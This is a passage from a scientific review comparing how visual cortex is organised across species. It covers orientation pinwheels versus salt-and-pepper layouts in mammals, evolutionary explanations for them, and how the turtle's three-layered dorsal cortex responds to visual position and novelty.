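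Weigand and Cuntz (2020), in *A simple model for detailed visual cortex maps predicts fixed hypercolumn sizes*, offer a reason why very small cortices should lack maps. Each neuron in their model has a fixed preferred angle θ and a fixed position in the visual field. Neurons i and j connect with probability

p_ij = e^(−d_ij/λ) × [0.3 + 0.7 × ((1 + cos 2(θ_i − θ_j))/2)^0.3]

where d_ij is the distance between their positions in the visual field and λ is the size of a receptive field. Two neurons at nearly the same position almost always connect if they prefer the same angle, and connect three times in ten if their angles differ by 90 degrees. An algorithm then arranges the neurons on a sheet so that those with similar connections lie close together, which keeps the wiring short.

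With the number of neurons held at 6,400, large receptive fields gave an orderly map of preferred angle but ruined the retinotopy. Small receptive fields kept the retinotopy but gave a salt-and-pepper layout. Both kinds of order were possible only with enough neurons. In real animals, receptive fields tend to be larger when V1 has fewer neurons, so a small V1 would lack one kind of order. Since every mammal studied has retinotopy, the missing one would be the orderly map of preferred angle.

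One model can therefore produce both layouts from the same connection rule. This fits recordings from mice, whose V1 neurons connect preferentially to neurons with similar tuning even though these are scattered. So a salt-and-pepper layout is not evidence of random wiring.

Weigand and Cuntz estimated the limit by dividing the number of V1 neurons in other species by about 27,000, the average number of neurons per pinwheel in six species with maps. A mouse has about 315,000 V1 neurons, enough for 12 pinwheels. Each pinwheel would take up so much of the visual field that the mouse could not detect most angles at any given place. The rat would have 27 pinwheels, the squirrel 100 and the rabbit 221. The tree shrew, which does have a map, has about 352. Weigand and Cuntz therefore put the limit at roughly 300. They based this figure on the gap between the rabbit and the tree shrew because their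 model can't handle enough neurons to predict it.

Ibbotson and Jung give the agouti 12 million V1 neurons, enough for about 450 pinwheels, and the wallaby 3.5 million, enough for about 130. If neuron number decided the matter, the agouti would have a map and the wallaby wouldn't, but the reverse is true. The agouti's count may be unreliable, but the wallaby would need more than twice its estimated number of neurons to reach the limit. A shortage of neurons may well explain why mice have no pinwheels, but it can't be the general rule.

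### How many V1 neurons share a retinal cell

Jang and colleagues proposed in 2020 that the important quantity is the retina-to-cortex ratio, the number of V1 neurons for each output cell of the retina. Their theory builds on the random-wiring account, in which a V1 neuron gets its preferred angle from a neighbouring pair of ON and OFF cells in the retina.

Suppose, hypothetically, that V1 has 100 neurons for every retinal output cell. Neighbouring V1 neurons then sample points on the retina that are only a tenth of the distance between retinal cells apart, because √100 = 10. They usually draw on the same ON–OFF pair and prefer nearly the same angle, so the preferred angle changes smoothly across the cortex. With only one V1 neuron per retinal cell, the sampled points are the full distance between retinal cells apart, so neighbouring neurons probably use different pairs and prefer unrelated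 angles.

Song, Jang and Paik (2019), in *Development of periodic and salt-and-pepper orientation maps from a common retinal origin*, had already made a similar argument that the sizes of the retina and V1 determine the layout. Lee, Jang and Paik (2016), in *Feedforward convergence between retina and primary visual cortex can determine the structure*, found evidence against an older proposal that the retina alone determines it. Under that proposal, the moiré pattern formed by the ON and OFF cells could produce a salt-and-pepper layout in V1 if it repeated over a very short distance. They estimated that distance from the retinas of rats and found it too long.

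As described earlier, real retinas are too irregular for the moiré part of the theory. The sampling part doesn't depend on regular grids, because neighbouring neurons that share inputs should prefer similar angles however those inputs are arranged. Consistent with this, the simulated V1 of Wang and colleagues switched from a salt-and-pepper layout to pinwheels as the overlap between inputs grew.

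Jang and colleagues also used a simpler ratio, the area of V1 divided by the area of the retina, but it has since failed to predict which species have pinwheels. Schmidt and Wolf calculate a ratio of 0.64 for the agouti and 0.4 for the mouse lemur. The tree shrew, which has pinwheels, has a ratio of 0.6, so the agouti should have them too and the mouse lemur probably shouldn't, but the opposite is true. The ratio of cell numbers has held up so far. *Orientation pinwheels in primary visual cortex of a highly visual marsupial* reports that it correctly predicts pinwheels in the wallaby, but the cell densities needed to test it on the agouti and the mouse lemur weren't available.

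### The density of thalamic input

Another theory concerns the density of the fibres that run from the thalamus to V1. The size of V1 grows roughly as the number of thalamic cells to the power 1.23, so doubling the cells makes V1 about 2.35 times as large, and each square millimetre receives about 15% fewer fibres. In an enlarged V1, fibres that carry signals from the same part of the visual field can spread out and form separate clusters, which could become the areas that respond most strongly to different angles. Closely packed fibres don't have enough space to separate.

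Ibbotson and Jung place the dividing line at about 2,000 fibres per square millimetre, with salt-and-pepper layouts in species above it and pinwheels in species below. They had no figures for the agouti or the wallaby, so they could not test their theory on the two animals that refute the rule based on neuron numbers.

*Interneuron and glial mechanisms underlying V1 orientation map dynamics* associates maps with a high density of thalamic input, which seems to be the opposite. The two accounts are compatible if "density" there means the number of fibres that sample each point of the visual field, because a large V1 can have many fibres per point but few per square millimetre.

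### What an animal looks at

Ibbotson and Jung favour the centre-to-periphery ratio, which is the density of output cells at the retina's densest point divided by the density at its edge. Species with a ratio below 4 have no pinwheels, and those with a ratio above 7 have them. They propose that a strong concentration of cells in one part of the retina goes with more fibres to the thalamus, which leads to a larger V1. The larger V1 would then provide the spacing that lets inputs form clusters. In mice and rabbits, most output cells of the retina instead send their fibres to the superior colliculus and other regions below the cortex.

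Way of life matters because it shapes the retina. Rabbits and agoutis have a horizontal band of fairly constant cell density, called a visual streak, which lets them watch the whole horizon for predators without moving their heads. Primates concentrate their cells at the centre and see fine detail there. Many animals combine the two arrangements. A sheep has a streak containing a dense patch for looking straight ahead, and the sheep's ratio is close to 9. Electrode recordings suggest that sheep also have an orderly map.

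Retinal design can also change quickly. Pugs, with short noses and forward-facing eyes, have a central concentration of cells, while greyhounds, with long noses and eyes further to the side, have a streak much like a rabbit's. Ibbotson and Jung suggest comparing V1 in the two breeds to test whether the retina influences V1's layout within a single species, but they doubt the experiment will ever be done because of public feeling about research on dogs.

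The table compares the main predictors. Most of the V1 areas and neuron counts come from Weigand and Cuntz, and most of the centre-to-periphery ratios from Ibbotson and Jung. "Miss" marks a species on the wrong side of the cut-off that best separates the other species. The cut-offs are about 35 mm² of V1, 7 million neurons, and an area ratio just under 0.6. A dash marks a missing value.

| Animal | Pinwheels | V1 area (mm²) | V1 neurons (millions) | V1 area ÷ retina area | Centre-to-periphery ratio |
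|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | No | 4 | 0.3 | – | below 4 |
| Rat | No | 8.5 | 0.7 | – | below 4 |
| Grey squirrel | No | 32 | 2.7 | – | below 4 |
| Rabbit | No | 74 (miss) | 5.9 | – | below 4 |
| Agouti | No | 320 (miss) | 12 (miss) | 0.64 (miss) | 2.9 |
| Tammar wallaby | Yes | – | 3.5 (miss) | – | 20 |
| Tree shrew | Yes | 42 | 8.1 | 0.6 | just under 8 |
| Ferret | Yes | – | 7.6 | – | 11 |
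| Mouse lemur | Yes | 49 | – | 0.4 (miss) | 22 |
| Cat | Yes | 345 | 27 | – | 36 |
| Galago | Yes | 200 | 42 | – | 44 |
| Owl monkey | Yes | 301 | 57 | – | 47 |
| Macaque | Yes | 1,073 | 240 | – | 60 |

The centre-to-periphery ratio classifies every species in the comparison correctly, but it isn't measured very exactly. Where a published map of the retina didn't reach the edge, Ibbotson and Jung halved the density at the outermost contour. An error from this kind of estimate could matter for the tree shrew, whose ratio is only just above the upper cut-off.

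They also suggested that the ratio determines how many pinwheels per square millimetre a species with a map has. This holds fairly well for cats and primates but not for the tree shrew. Its ratio is the lowest in the table among species with a map, yet it has 9.4 pinwheels per square millimetre, more than the macaque's 8.

### Imaging a marsupial

In their 2020 review, Ibbotson and Jung used the wallaby to compare two theories, because its centre-to-periphery ratio of 20 implied that it should have pinwheels while its neuron count implied that it shouldn't. Jung, Almasi and colleagues, including Ibbotson, then tested this by imaging V1 in six adult wallabies while gratings drifted across a screen in 16 directions, and found pinwheels in all six.

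Pinwheel density averaged 2.81 in the two animals whose imaged area represented central vision. In the other four, whose imaged area represented peripheral vision, it averaged 2.53 and the layout was partly striped. Bands that preferred horizontal edges alternated with bands that preferred vertical ones, and the pinwheels lay along the borders between them. Angles near horizontal and vertical took up about 76% of the map in the peripheral region, compared with 65% in the central region. Cats have a similar mixture of stripes and pinwheels in the area next to V1.

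Jung and colleagues checked the images with electrodes. Of 195 wallaby neurons, 76% were edge-tuned, compared with 71% in cats under the same analysis. For 49 neurons near the surface, the preferred angle typically differed by only 8 degrees from the one the map showed at that spot. When they lowered electrodes straight down through the cortex, the standard deviation of the preferred angles along each track averaged about 24 degrees. An even spread over all 180 degrees would have given about 52, so the wallaby does seem to have columns of similarly tuned cells.

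This is good evidence that one marsupial species has pinwheels. It is weaker evidence that the centre-to-periphery ratio predicts them, because the same result follows from a much simpler rule, that all mammals except rodents and rabbits have pinwheels.

### Which layout came first?

Jung and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the wallaby's pinwheels. The common ancestor of marsupials and placental mammals may already have had pinwheels, which the ancestor of Glires then lost. They suggest that genes controlling the long-range connections in V1 may have been switched off in that lineage. Alternatively, the common ancestor may have had a salt-and-pepper layout, and the wallaby's lineage acquired pinwheels independently of the other lineages that have them.

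If every change is equally likely, the common ancestor more likely had pinwheels, because the family tree then needs only one change, their loss in Glires. A salt-and-pepper ancestor would require at least three changes. For instance, pinwheels could have arisen separately in marsupials, in the lineage of cats and sheep, and in the lineage of primates and tree shrews. Jung and colleagues lean towards ancestral pinwheels for this reason.

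Schmidt and Wolf, writing before the full wallaby study but aware of its early results, think a salt-and-pepper ancestor is plausible. They argue that similar visual environments could have led several lineages to evolve pinwheels independently. They point to recently evolved genes that are active in the developing primate brain, and to primate V1, which has up to 2.5 times as many neurons beneath each square millimetre as V1 in Glires. Both layouts also vary little within the groups that have them, which suggests to them that pinwheels appeared suddenly rather than gradually as the lineages separated.

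Counting changes on the evolutionary tree is a weak method if some changes are much easier than others. Pinwheels form spontaneously in models once the connections have the right reach, so gaining them three times may not be very unlikely. The ancestor's small brain is stronger evidence that it lacked pinwheels. Keil and Wolf calculated that its visual cortex probably had room for only a few areas of Λ², and column spacing shrinks little even in an animal as small as the mouse lemur.

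Jung and colleagues make a suggestion that fits both facts. All mammals may have the genes needed for pinwheels but form them only in species whose way of life requires a highly concentrated retina and an enlarged V1. The developmental machinery would then be homologous and the layouts convergent. This seems the most plausible account at present, but it leaves open whether a rodent could ever form a map. The agouti has a large V1 but no map, possibly because its retina is not concentrated.

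### One branch of the family tree

All five mammals without pinwheels in the table belong to Glires, so they may have inherited the layout from one ancestor. Any other trait that Glires inherited from that ancestor would then perfectly separate the species with pinwheels from those without, even if it had nothing to do with vision. For example, rodents and rabbits share front teeth that never stop growing, and this trait predicts the layout as well as the centre-to-periphery ratio does.

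Neuron number could fail as a predictor because both groups include animals above and below the proposed cut-off. The agouti has more neurons than some animals with pinwheels, and the wallaby has fewer than some animals without them. By contrast, every member of Glires in the table has a centre-to-periphery ratio below 4 and every other mammal has one above 7, so the data can't separate the effect of the retina from that of ancestry. Schmidt and Wolf make the same objection, though they agree that the ratio is a good predictor.

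They propose another predictor, the number of V1 neurons beneath each square millimetre of surface, relative to body size. Larger rodents have fewer neurons per unit of cortical surface, which would explain why the agouti lacks pinwheels despite its large V1. But this measure also separates Glires from the other species, so it has the same problem. A third candidate is the reach of astrocytes, star-shaped support cells that may limit how far excitation spreads and are small in rodents. Weigand and Cuntz doubt that astrocytes set the size of columns. If they did, a constant number of neurons per pinwheel would require astrocyte size to vary with neuron density, and the reported sizes don't.

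To separate the effect of the retina from that of ancestry, researchers need a rodent with a high centre-to-periphery ratio or some other mammal with a low one. The fruit bat, which isn't a member of Glires, comes closest. Its ratio is 4.5, and nobody has imaged a species with a ratio between 4 and 7. If the bat had a salt-and-pepper layout, the layout would no longer be peculiar to Glires. Finding pinwheels would be less informative, because researchers could keep the retinal theory by lowering its upper cut-off.

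### Owls and pigeons

Birds have no six-layered cortex, but a part of their forebrain called the Wulst receives visual signals through the thalamus. According to Schmidt and Wolf, imaging has revealed an orderly map of preferred angle in the barn owl's Wulst but not in the pigeon's, where cells favour vertical edges. Pigeons have considerable visual acuity, so poor sight doesn't explain their lack of a map.

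Owls have such a map, so it doesn't require mammalian cortex. Its absence in pigeons means that whatever happened in the ancestor of rodents and rabbits (Glires) can't be the only possible cause of lacking a map. The two birds also fit the idea that way of life matters, since owls are hunters with forward-facing eyes, while pigeons have eyes on the sides of their heads and feed mostly on seeds.

However, the two species compared differ in many other ways, and some mammals, including ferrets and tree shrews, have pinwheels without forward-facing eyes. Imaging several more birds, including closely related species with different retinas, would be a much better test. It might also be easier than finding a rodent with a primate-like retina.

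### Do mice have columns after all?

So far "no pinwheels" has meant no large-scale map of preferred angle. Goltstein, Laubender and colleagues (2025) showed in *A column-like organization for ocular dominance in mouse visual cortex* that neurons in mouse V1 have a column-like arrangement by eye preference. Researchers had often said that rodent V1 has no columns of any kind.

The researchers studied nine mice genetically altered so that their neurons make a fluorescent protein that reveals activity. They showed gratings to one eye at a time and recorded about 5,800 responsive neurons per mouse in the middle layer of V1. Each neuron got a score between −1, if it responded only to the eye on the same side of the head as the recorded cortex, and +1, if it responded only to the opposite eye. The average score was 0.31, because the opposite eye dominates V1 in mice, but it fell to −0.07 in patches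 about 162 micrometres wide. Most mice had two or three of these patches in the imaged part of the region that receives input from both eyes.

The patches disappeared when the researchers shuffled the scores among neurons, so they were not an accident of sampling. They also weakened when the researchers swapped the scores of cells a short distance apart. Such swaps leave the border between monocular and binocular cortex in place, so the patches couldn't be a side effect of that border. Recordings at other depths showed the same preferences above and below each patch, which means the patches extend through the cortex like columns.

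The mice still had no map of preferred angle. Goltstein and colleagues measured how strongly neighbouring cells agreed on an angle, on a scale from 0 to 1, and found about 0.12, compared with 0.10 for shuffled data. The eye-preference patches are also less distinct than the columns of cats and monkeys. They don't form stripes, and their average eye-preference score is just below zero, which means that many of their cells respond well to both eyes. The patches might be regions that combine the two eyes' signals, in which case they wouldn't be equivalent to columns in other mammals.

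The mouse lemur has the opposite combination. Ho and colleagues found pinwheels in its V1 but no map of eye preference, though they warn that their imaging might have missed a faint one. Some squirrel monkeys have full eye-preference columns, while others have almost none. Because a species can have one kind of column and lack another, it makes little sense to ask whether it "has columns" without specifying the kind.

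The discovery also counts against the neuron-number theory, which had predicted that mouse V1 was too small to group cells by eye. The theory could still be partly right, because the coverage problem could prevent pinwheels in a mouse without preventing patches of eye preference. Eye preference has only two main values, so a small patch of cortex can include both, whereas a full range of angles takes up more room.

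Preferred angles aren't completely random in mice, since cells close together tend to prefer similar angles. Ringach, Mineault and colleagues (2016), in *Spatial clustering of tuning in mouse primary visual cortex*, found that cells at different depths also tend to cluster by tuning. They call this a degraded version of the layout in higher mammals and think the two might have a common origin. The agouti has similar small clusters.

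These clusters are only about 50 micrometres wide in mice, and Ho and colleagues argue that they can't be miniature primate columns, because primate columns hardly shrink with body size. This rules out a simple scaling from one to the other, but a shared developmental process could still stop at small clusters in one lineage and produce a map in another.

Mice do have a large-scale map of preferred angle outside V1, in the superior colliculus. *Preference for concentric orientations in the mouse superior colliculus* describes columns of cells whose preferred angles follow circles around the centre of vision. Cells prefer horizontal edges directly above the centre and vertical ones directly to the side. The map is orderly, but each part of the visual field has cells for only some angles. Weigand and Cuntz thought a small V1 would have to make this same compromise. The colliculus may be able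 to do without the other angles because V1 still has cells for every angle at each place.

The map may depend partly on the images used to measure it. *Shared computational principles for mouse superior colliculus and primate population orientation selectivity* (Kuo, Gardner and Merriam, 2025) discusses an imaging study in which the colliculus map changed with the size and shape of the stimulus and the width of its stripes. A cell's position in such a map doesn't tell us its preferred angle in general. Even so, the colliculus map makes it hard to argue that mouse neurons can't form large-scale order.

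### Scattered cells and clustered synapses

V1 neurons in rodents and cats differ in their tuning as well as their layout. Schmidt and Wolf report that when the stripes of a grating become half as wide, the preferred angle of a mouse or agouti neuron can shift by about 30 degrees, while a cat neuron's stays the same. A model reproduces these shifts by giving each rodent neuron a random mixture of inputs that prefer different angles. A cat neuron and a mouse neuron with the same tuning to one grating may therefore respond differently to another.

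Species also differ in how synapses are arranged along a single neuron's dendrites, the branches that receive its input. Neighbouring synapses tend to carry signals tuned to similar angles in ferrets, and signals from overlapping parts of the visual field in mice. Kirchner and Gjorgjieva (2021), in *Emergence of local and global synaptic organization on cortical dendrites*, reproduced both arrangements with one learning rule, in which nearby synapses support each other if they are active together and compete if they aren't.

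In the model, the result depends on the size of the receptive fields and on how much of the visual field a given stretch of cortex represents. In the ferret, a neuron's inputs all respond to roughly the same place, so two of them tend to be active together if they prefer the same angle. In the mouse, the inputs cover a wider area, so their receptive fields must first overlap, and this overlap matters more than the preferred angle.

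In this case, two species could follow the same rule and end up with different arrangements, without separate genetic plans, because their cortices sample the world at different scales. This doesn't explain pinwheels, which concern the positions of whole cells.

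## The three-layered cortex of reptiles: inherited cells, different computation

Mice have edge-tuned cells scattered across their visual cortex. Nobody has found such cells in the turtle's visual cortex, called the dorsal cortex, although many biologists consider it homologous to the mammalian neocortex. The dorsal cortex belongs to the pallium, the upper part of the vertebrate forebrain, from which the cortex of both mammals and reptiles develops. Turtles and mammals share some cell types there, so comparing them can show how far inherited cells determine what a cortex responds to.

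### A single sheet of pyramidal cells

The dorsal cortex has three layers, with most of its cell bodies in the middle one. The layers above and below consist mostly of fibres and dendrites, with scattered inhibitory cells. Some 80–90% of the neurons in the dorsal cortex are pyramidal cells, which excite other cells (Crockett, Wright and colleagues, 2015, *Turtle Dorsal Cortex Pyramidal Neurons Comprise Two Distinct Cell Types*). In the mammalian neocortex, different kinds of excitatory cells occupy different layers, and layer 4 is the main target of fibres from the visual thalamus.

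The turtle's thalamic fibres run sideways through the outermost tenth of a millimetre of the cortex and form synapses along the way, so one fibre can reach cells far apart. *Visually-evoked dynamics in turtle dorsal cortex examined using large-scale, chronic electrocorticogram recordings* (Schneider, 2015) cites counts in which local inhibitory cells received about six times as many thalamic synapses as pyramidal cells. A flash of light gives the pyramidal cells a brief mixture of excitation and inhibition, then a longer period of inhibition alone.

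Visual signals also reach the dorsal cortex by a longer route. They travel from the retina to the optic tectum, then to the nucleus rotundus, a different part of the thalamus, and then to the dorsal ventricular ridge, a mass of pallium that bulges inwards beneath the cortex. The ridge sends fibres to the dorsal cortex.

*Neuron Names* places the dorsal cortex between the olfactory cortex and the medial cortex. The medial cortex is homologous to the hippocampus, which mammals use for memory and navigation. In mammals, visual signals pass through a series of cortical areas between V1 and the hippocampus. In turtles, the first cortical area for vision sends fibres directly to the medial cortex next to it.

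### Receptive fields as wide as the visual field

In 2018, Fournier and colleagues in Gilles Laurent's department at the Max Planck Institute for Brain Research reported that most turtle cortical cells responded to stimuli almost anywhere in the visual field of the opposite eye. The institute's *How turtles analyze their visual environment* (2018) attributes this partly to the fibres from the thalamus, which lack the point-to-point arrangement found in mammals.

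Some older evidence suggests a faint map of the visual field. Schneider reviews recordings from the 1970s in which different parts of the field produced the strongest responses in different, very large regions of the cortex. Later fibre tracing supported a map of left–right position but not of height. Fournier and colleagues, however, found no clear retinotopy.

It's easy to see why such wide receptive fields would work against edge tuning. In a simple model, a cell's response is

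r = Σ_p w(p) I(p)

where I(p) is the brightness at point p and w(p) is the strength of the cell's input from there. If w is the same everywhere, r depends only on the total amount of light, and rotating an edge about the centre of the visual field doesn't change it. An edge-tuned cell needs a more particular arrangement, such as strong inputs along one line and weak ones beside it. The turtle's receptive fields aren't perfectly uniform, so this model doesn't rule out slight preferences. But *The turtle visual system mediates a complex spatiotemporal transformation*, from a different laboratory, also reports large receptive fields with some internal structure and no tuning to direction of motion.

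Even so, the cortex retains information about position. When Fournier and colleagues repeatedly stimulated one place, only responses to that place weakened. If the cell had been generally fatigued, its responses would have weakened everywhere, so the circuit must keep inputs from different places at least partly separate. Becker and colleagues note that this adaptation was absent from the part of the thalamus that supplies the direct route, which suggests that it arises in the cortex.

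The position and identity of a stimulus could also be worked out from the responses of a few tens of neurons. This is possible even if each neuron carries very little information. Suppose that moving a stimulus from one place to another changes each neuron's average response by δ, upwards in some neurons and downwards in others, and that responses vary from trial to trial with a standard deviation of σ. If the variation is independent across N neurons, the separation between the two places is

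d′ = √N × δ/σ

With δ = 0.4σ, the best possible guess from one neuron would be right about 58% of the time. With 25 neurons, d′ is 2 and accuracy rises to 84%. The geometry of population activity can therefore encode position even when single cells are barely tuned to it.

Schneider's recordings suggest that the turtle cortex is sensitive to the overall structure of a scene. Awake turtles watched natural images and films on a half-spherical screen while a grid of electrodes recorded from the surface of the cortex. Natural scenes evoked stronger rhythmic activity than versions whose spatial or temporal structure had been disrupted. Measures of the whole picture, such as its range of brightness and mix of fine and coarse detail, accounted for about 32% of the variation in the rhythms' strength.

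### A triangle in an unexpected place

Becker and colleagues wanted to know whether adaptation to position also occurs in awake turtles, which move their heads constantly. They implanted flexible probes with 32 electrodes in the dorsal cortex and fixed each turtle's shell to a pedestal about 15 cm from a screen, leaving the head free to move. A white triangle appeared on the screen for two seconds at a time, with five seconds of darkness in between. It was usually in the same place (the standard position), but about one time in ten it appeared elsewhere (a deviant position).

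The researchers mainly analysed the local field potential, a voltage that reflects the combined activity of many cells around an electrode. They used principal components analysis to reduce each response to a single number, then compared the average for the 20 deviant trials in a session with the averages they got after randomly shuffling the trial labels.

Across 50 sessions with 11 turtles, responses to triangles in deviant positions were clearly stronger. The difference was significant in 28 individual sessions, compared with the one or two expected by chance. Ten of the turtles had at least one such session.

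The details fit a response to novelty. The first ten triangles in the standard position, shown before that position had become familiar, also evoked strong responses. The standard triangle that came straight after a deviant one didn't evoke a strong response, so a change of position wasn't enough by itself. Control sessions in which every position was equally likely showed no bias towards particular places that could explain the result. Becker and colleagues also found the effect in 24 sessions with three other turtles, which saw a turtle's head emerge at various points in a picture of their home pond.

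### Does the response ignore where the turtle is looking?

Head movements should have disrupted any adaptation tied to a fixed place on the retina. Becker and colleagues tracked the head in 23 sessions with eight turtles. Responses were about equally strong whether the head pointed more than 15 degrees left or right of its average direction, and triangles in deviant positions evoked stronger responses at all head angles. They chose sessions with a significant deviant effect, so the effect was bound to look large, but this choice doesn't explain the lack of a left–right difference.

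The team mounted small cameras on the heads of three turtles for 12 sessions to check whether the eyes turned to cancel the head movements and kept the image in the same place on the retina. The eyes did not compensate, and the results were the same when the analysis used the combined angle of head and eyes.

The cortex could also have adapted separately to each view. In that case, the standard triangle should evoke a strong response whenever the turtle sees it from a new angle, and it did not. However, this test is weaker than it sounds, because the triangle was very large. From 15 cm, its 9 cm side covers an angle of about

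2 × arctan(4.5/15) ≈ 33 degrees

Becker and colleagues counted a view as new if the turtle's head angle differed by at least 5 degrees from every earlier one. After a turn of 5 degrees, about 70% of the triangle would still fall on the same part of the retina, so ordinary adaptation there could keep the response weak. The left–right comparison doesn't rule out adaptation, because by then the turtles had seen the standard triangle many times from both sides. A stricter test would use smaller shapes and compare standard and deviant trials in which the image fell on the same part of the retina.

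Another result supports the idea that the cortex responds to novelty in the outside world. In 27 sessions with nine turtles, head movements without a new stimulus evoked weaker responses than the triangles did, even though turning the head shifts the whole scene across the retina. The response evidently doesn't depend only on how much the retinal image changes.

### The argument against a hierarchy

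Becker and colleagues infer that the earliest cortex could already compute view-invariant responses, and that the local filters of V1 evolved later, possibly to refine those responses. They argue that an animal needs to detect a predator wherever its own eyes are pointing. Cells with small retinal receptive fields change their activity with every eye movement, so they would help little without further processing.

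They also challenge the usual explanation of how brains achieve invariance. According to this explanation, early cells detect simple features at particular places, and later cells combine their outputs over many places. If f(x) is the response of a triangle detector at retinal position x, a later cell could compute

R = max_x f(x)

R is high if there is a triangle anywhere. Repeating this kind of step over several areas would produce cells that recognise an object regardless of position or size. But the turtle has no long chain of cortical areas, and its first visual area already seems to respond similarly wherever the image falls on the retina.

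This is a real puzzle, but the turtle and the hierarchical model are solving different problems. R has the same value for a triangle in the standard position and one in a deviant position, because combining responses in this way discards position. The turtle's cortex has to ignore position on the retina while keeping track of position in the world. Along one axis, the two are related by

position in the world = position relative to the gaze + direction of the gaze

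If a turtle looks 30 degrees to the right and sees a triangle 10 degrees to the left of its gaze, the triangle is 20 degrees to the right of straight ahead. If it then looks 10 degrees to the left, the same triangle is 30 degrees to the right of its gaze. The cortex could combine visual signals with signals about the head and eyes, or compare the triangle with other things in view. (*Spatial Modulation of Primate Inferotemporal Responses by Eye Position* describes how monkey neurons with retinal receptive fields can jointly represent where a stimulus is relative to the head. To get its position in the world, a brain would still have to add the direction of the head.)

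The experiment demonstrates an ability that the usual model doesn't explain, but it doesn't show that brains can recognise objects without a hierarchy. Becker and colleagues' test concerned where a stimulus appeared and didn't examine whether the cortex could identify it. Showing recognition would require evidence that the cortex can distinguish a triangle from another shape across changes of gaze.

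The turtle may also have a hierarchy outside its cortex. Signals on the longer route pass through the tectum, the nucleus rotundus and the dorsal ventricular ridge before reaching the dorsal cortex. Schneider cites studies in which the projection from the tectum to the nucleus rotundus was not retinotopic, and cells in the ridge had receptive fields at least 140 degrees wide. A few cells in the ridge also responded selectively to novel stimuli. Some of the invariance could therefore come from the ridge.

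Field potentials can't easily settle this, because they reflect both incoming signals and locally generated activity. Becker and colleagues recorded the pulses of individual neurons in only a few sessions and did not analyse them statistically, so it is unclear whether single cells show the same invariance, or how many do. Silencing the ridge during the experiment would directly test whether the dorsal cortex depends on it.

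Birds seem to process visual objects in stages. *Comprehensive approach to characterize the circuit between the E and the MVL* describes a pathway in which one area of the pallium mainly handles simple features such as colour and edge angle, and a later one contributes to invariant object recognition. The sequence resembles the one in mammals, although the two areas aren't layers of a neocortex.

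### Turtles are not ancestors

According to American Friends of Tel Aviv University's *Turtles' brains illuminate evolutionary developments dating back hundreds of millions of years*, a sophisticated mechanism found in both mammals and turtles probably existed in their common ancestor. But both lineages have kept evolving since they split, so the mechanism could have arisen separately in each. Turtles could also have lost edge-tuned cells that their ancestors had.

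Evidence from birds makes such a loss more plausible. *Multimodality in the Collicular Pathway* reports that the barn owl's Wulst has cells tuned to edge angle and to differences between the two eyes' images, much like those in mammalian V1. Genetic evidence places turtles closer to birds than to lizards or mammals. If the common ancestor of mammals, birds and turtles had edge-tuned cells in its pallium, a single loss in turtles could explain the pattern in these three groups. Otherwise, mammals and birds must have gained them separately.

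A simple count of changes therefore favours an ancestor with edge tuning, whereas Becker and colleagues propose one without it. As with pinwheels, the count means little if the trait is easy to gain, and models of sparse coding and Hebbian learning suggest that edge tuning may well be. Recordings from lizards would help, because their lineage split off before turtles and birds separated from each other. If lizards had edge-tuned cortical cells, turtles would look like the exception. If they didn't, an ancestor with edge tuning and one without it would require the same number of changes.

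### Which part of a mammal's brain is the right comparison?

Much of the contrast between turtles and mammals comes from comparing the turtle's dorsal cortex with mammalian V1. Both receive direct visual input from the thalamus, but the dorsal cortex also lies next to the hippocampal homologue. Becker and colleagues suggest that it may function more like the perirhinal and postrhinal cortices, areas beside the mammalian hippocampus that respond to particular objects and are involved in learning about places.

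The retrosplenial cortex is another candidate for comparison with the turtle's dorsal cortex. Wei, Couto and colleagues (2026), in *Anterior and posterior retrosplenial cortex form distinct visuospatial circuits in the mouse*, studied how it combines visual signals with information about the animal's position during navigation. Gene activity also gives the comparison some support. *Spatially resolved cell atlas of the teleost telencephalon* found a group of fish cells that most resembled cells from the turtle's dorsal cortex and the mouse's retrosplenial cortex. But the region containing those cells, as a whole, was more like the turtle's dorsal ventricular ridge and the mouse's visual cortex. Evidence from fish is only indirect evidence of how turtle and mouse areas correspond, and here it depends on whether one compares cells or regions.

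Mammals also have cells with wide receptive fields. *Visual Pathways Serving Motion Detection in the Mammalian Brain* describes areas outside the main route to V1 whose cells respond across almost the entire visual field and have no retinotopic order. A mammal can therefore have both V1 and areas that resemble the turtle's cortex in this respect.

Responses to novelty alone can't identify the right counterpart, because Becker and colleagues acknowledge that mammals also have them in primary sensory areas. A closer comparison would present the same oddball sequence to freely looking mice and record from V1, the retrosplenial cortex and the areas beside the hippocampus. Early visual areas in mice and monkeys are very sensitive to shifts of gaze, so the position-based effect should be weaker there if the comparison with areas near the hippocampus is right.

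### Old inhibitory cells and new excitatory ones

In *Evolution of pallium, hippocampus, and cortical cell types revealed by single-cell transcriptomics* (2018), Tosches and colleagues measured the messenger RNA in individual cells from the pallium of turtles and lizards. This RNA shows which genes a cell is using, so they could group cells by gene activity and look for matching groups in mammals. The Max Planck Institute for Brain Research has published their data, which include 18,828 turtle cells, 5,901 of them neurons, and 4,187 lizard cells.

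Inhibitory neurons matched well between reptiles and mammals, and the main mammalian classes seem to have existed in the common ancestor of mammals, reptiles and birds. Excitatory neurons differed much more. Tosches and colleagues conclude that the layers of the neocortex consist of new cell types, which arose as older gene-control programs diversified. The Max Planck Society's *Tracing cerebral cortex evolution* (2018) adds that reptiles have counterparts of neurons in the mammalian hippocampus.

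In *A common developmental plan for neocortical gene-expressing neurons in the pallium*, Suzuki and Hirata (2014) examined where eight genes that distinguish layers in the mammalian neocortex are active in turtle and chick embryos. Genes typical of layer 5 were active towards the middle of the brain, and genes typical of layers 2 and 3 towards the side. Cells that are stacked in mammals may therefore have counterparts that lie side by side in turtles and birds.

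The exception was *Rorb*, a marker of layer 4. It was undetectable in the turtle's pallium at every stage they examined, though weakly active in the chick's. This is suggestive because layer 4 receives the thalamic fibres in mammals. But evidence from a single gene can't prove that a whole cell type is missing or that two cell types are homologous.

### Did the circuits evolve once or several times?

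Mammals, birds and reptiles all have similar pallial circuits, in which one group of excitatory cells receives signals from the thalamus, a second combines them, and a third sends the result to other parts of the brain. Supporters of homology argue that the common ancestor already had such a circuit, citing these connections, shared genes and the cells' similar electrical properties.

Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025) favour convergence in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*. They traced how sensory circuits develop in chicks, geckos and mice. To learn when each part of the circuit formed in chicks, they injected a substance that dividing cells build into their DNA, and later checked which neurons contained it. They also compared gene activity in young neurons from chicks and mice.

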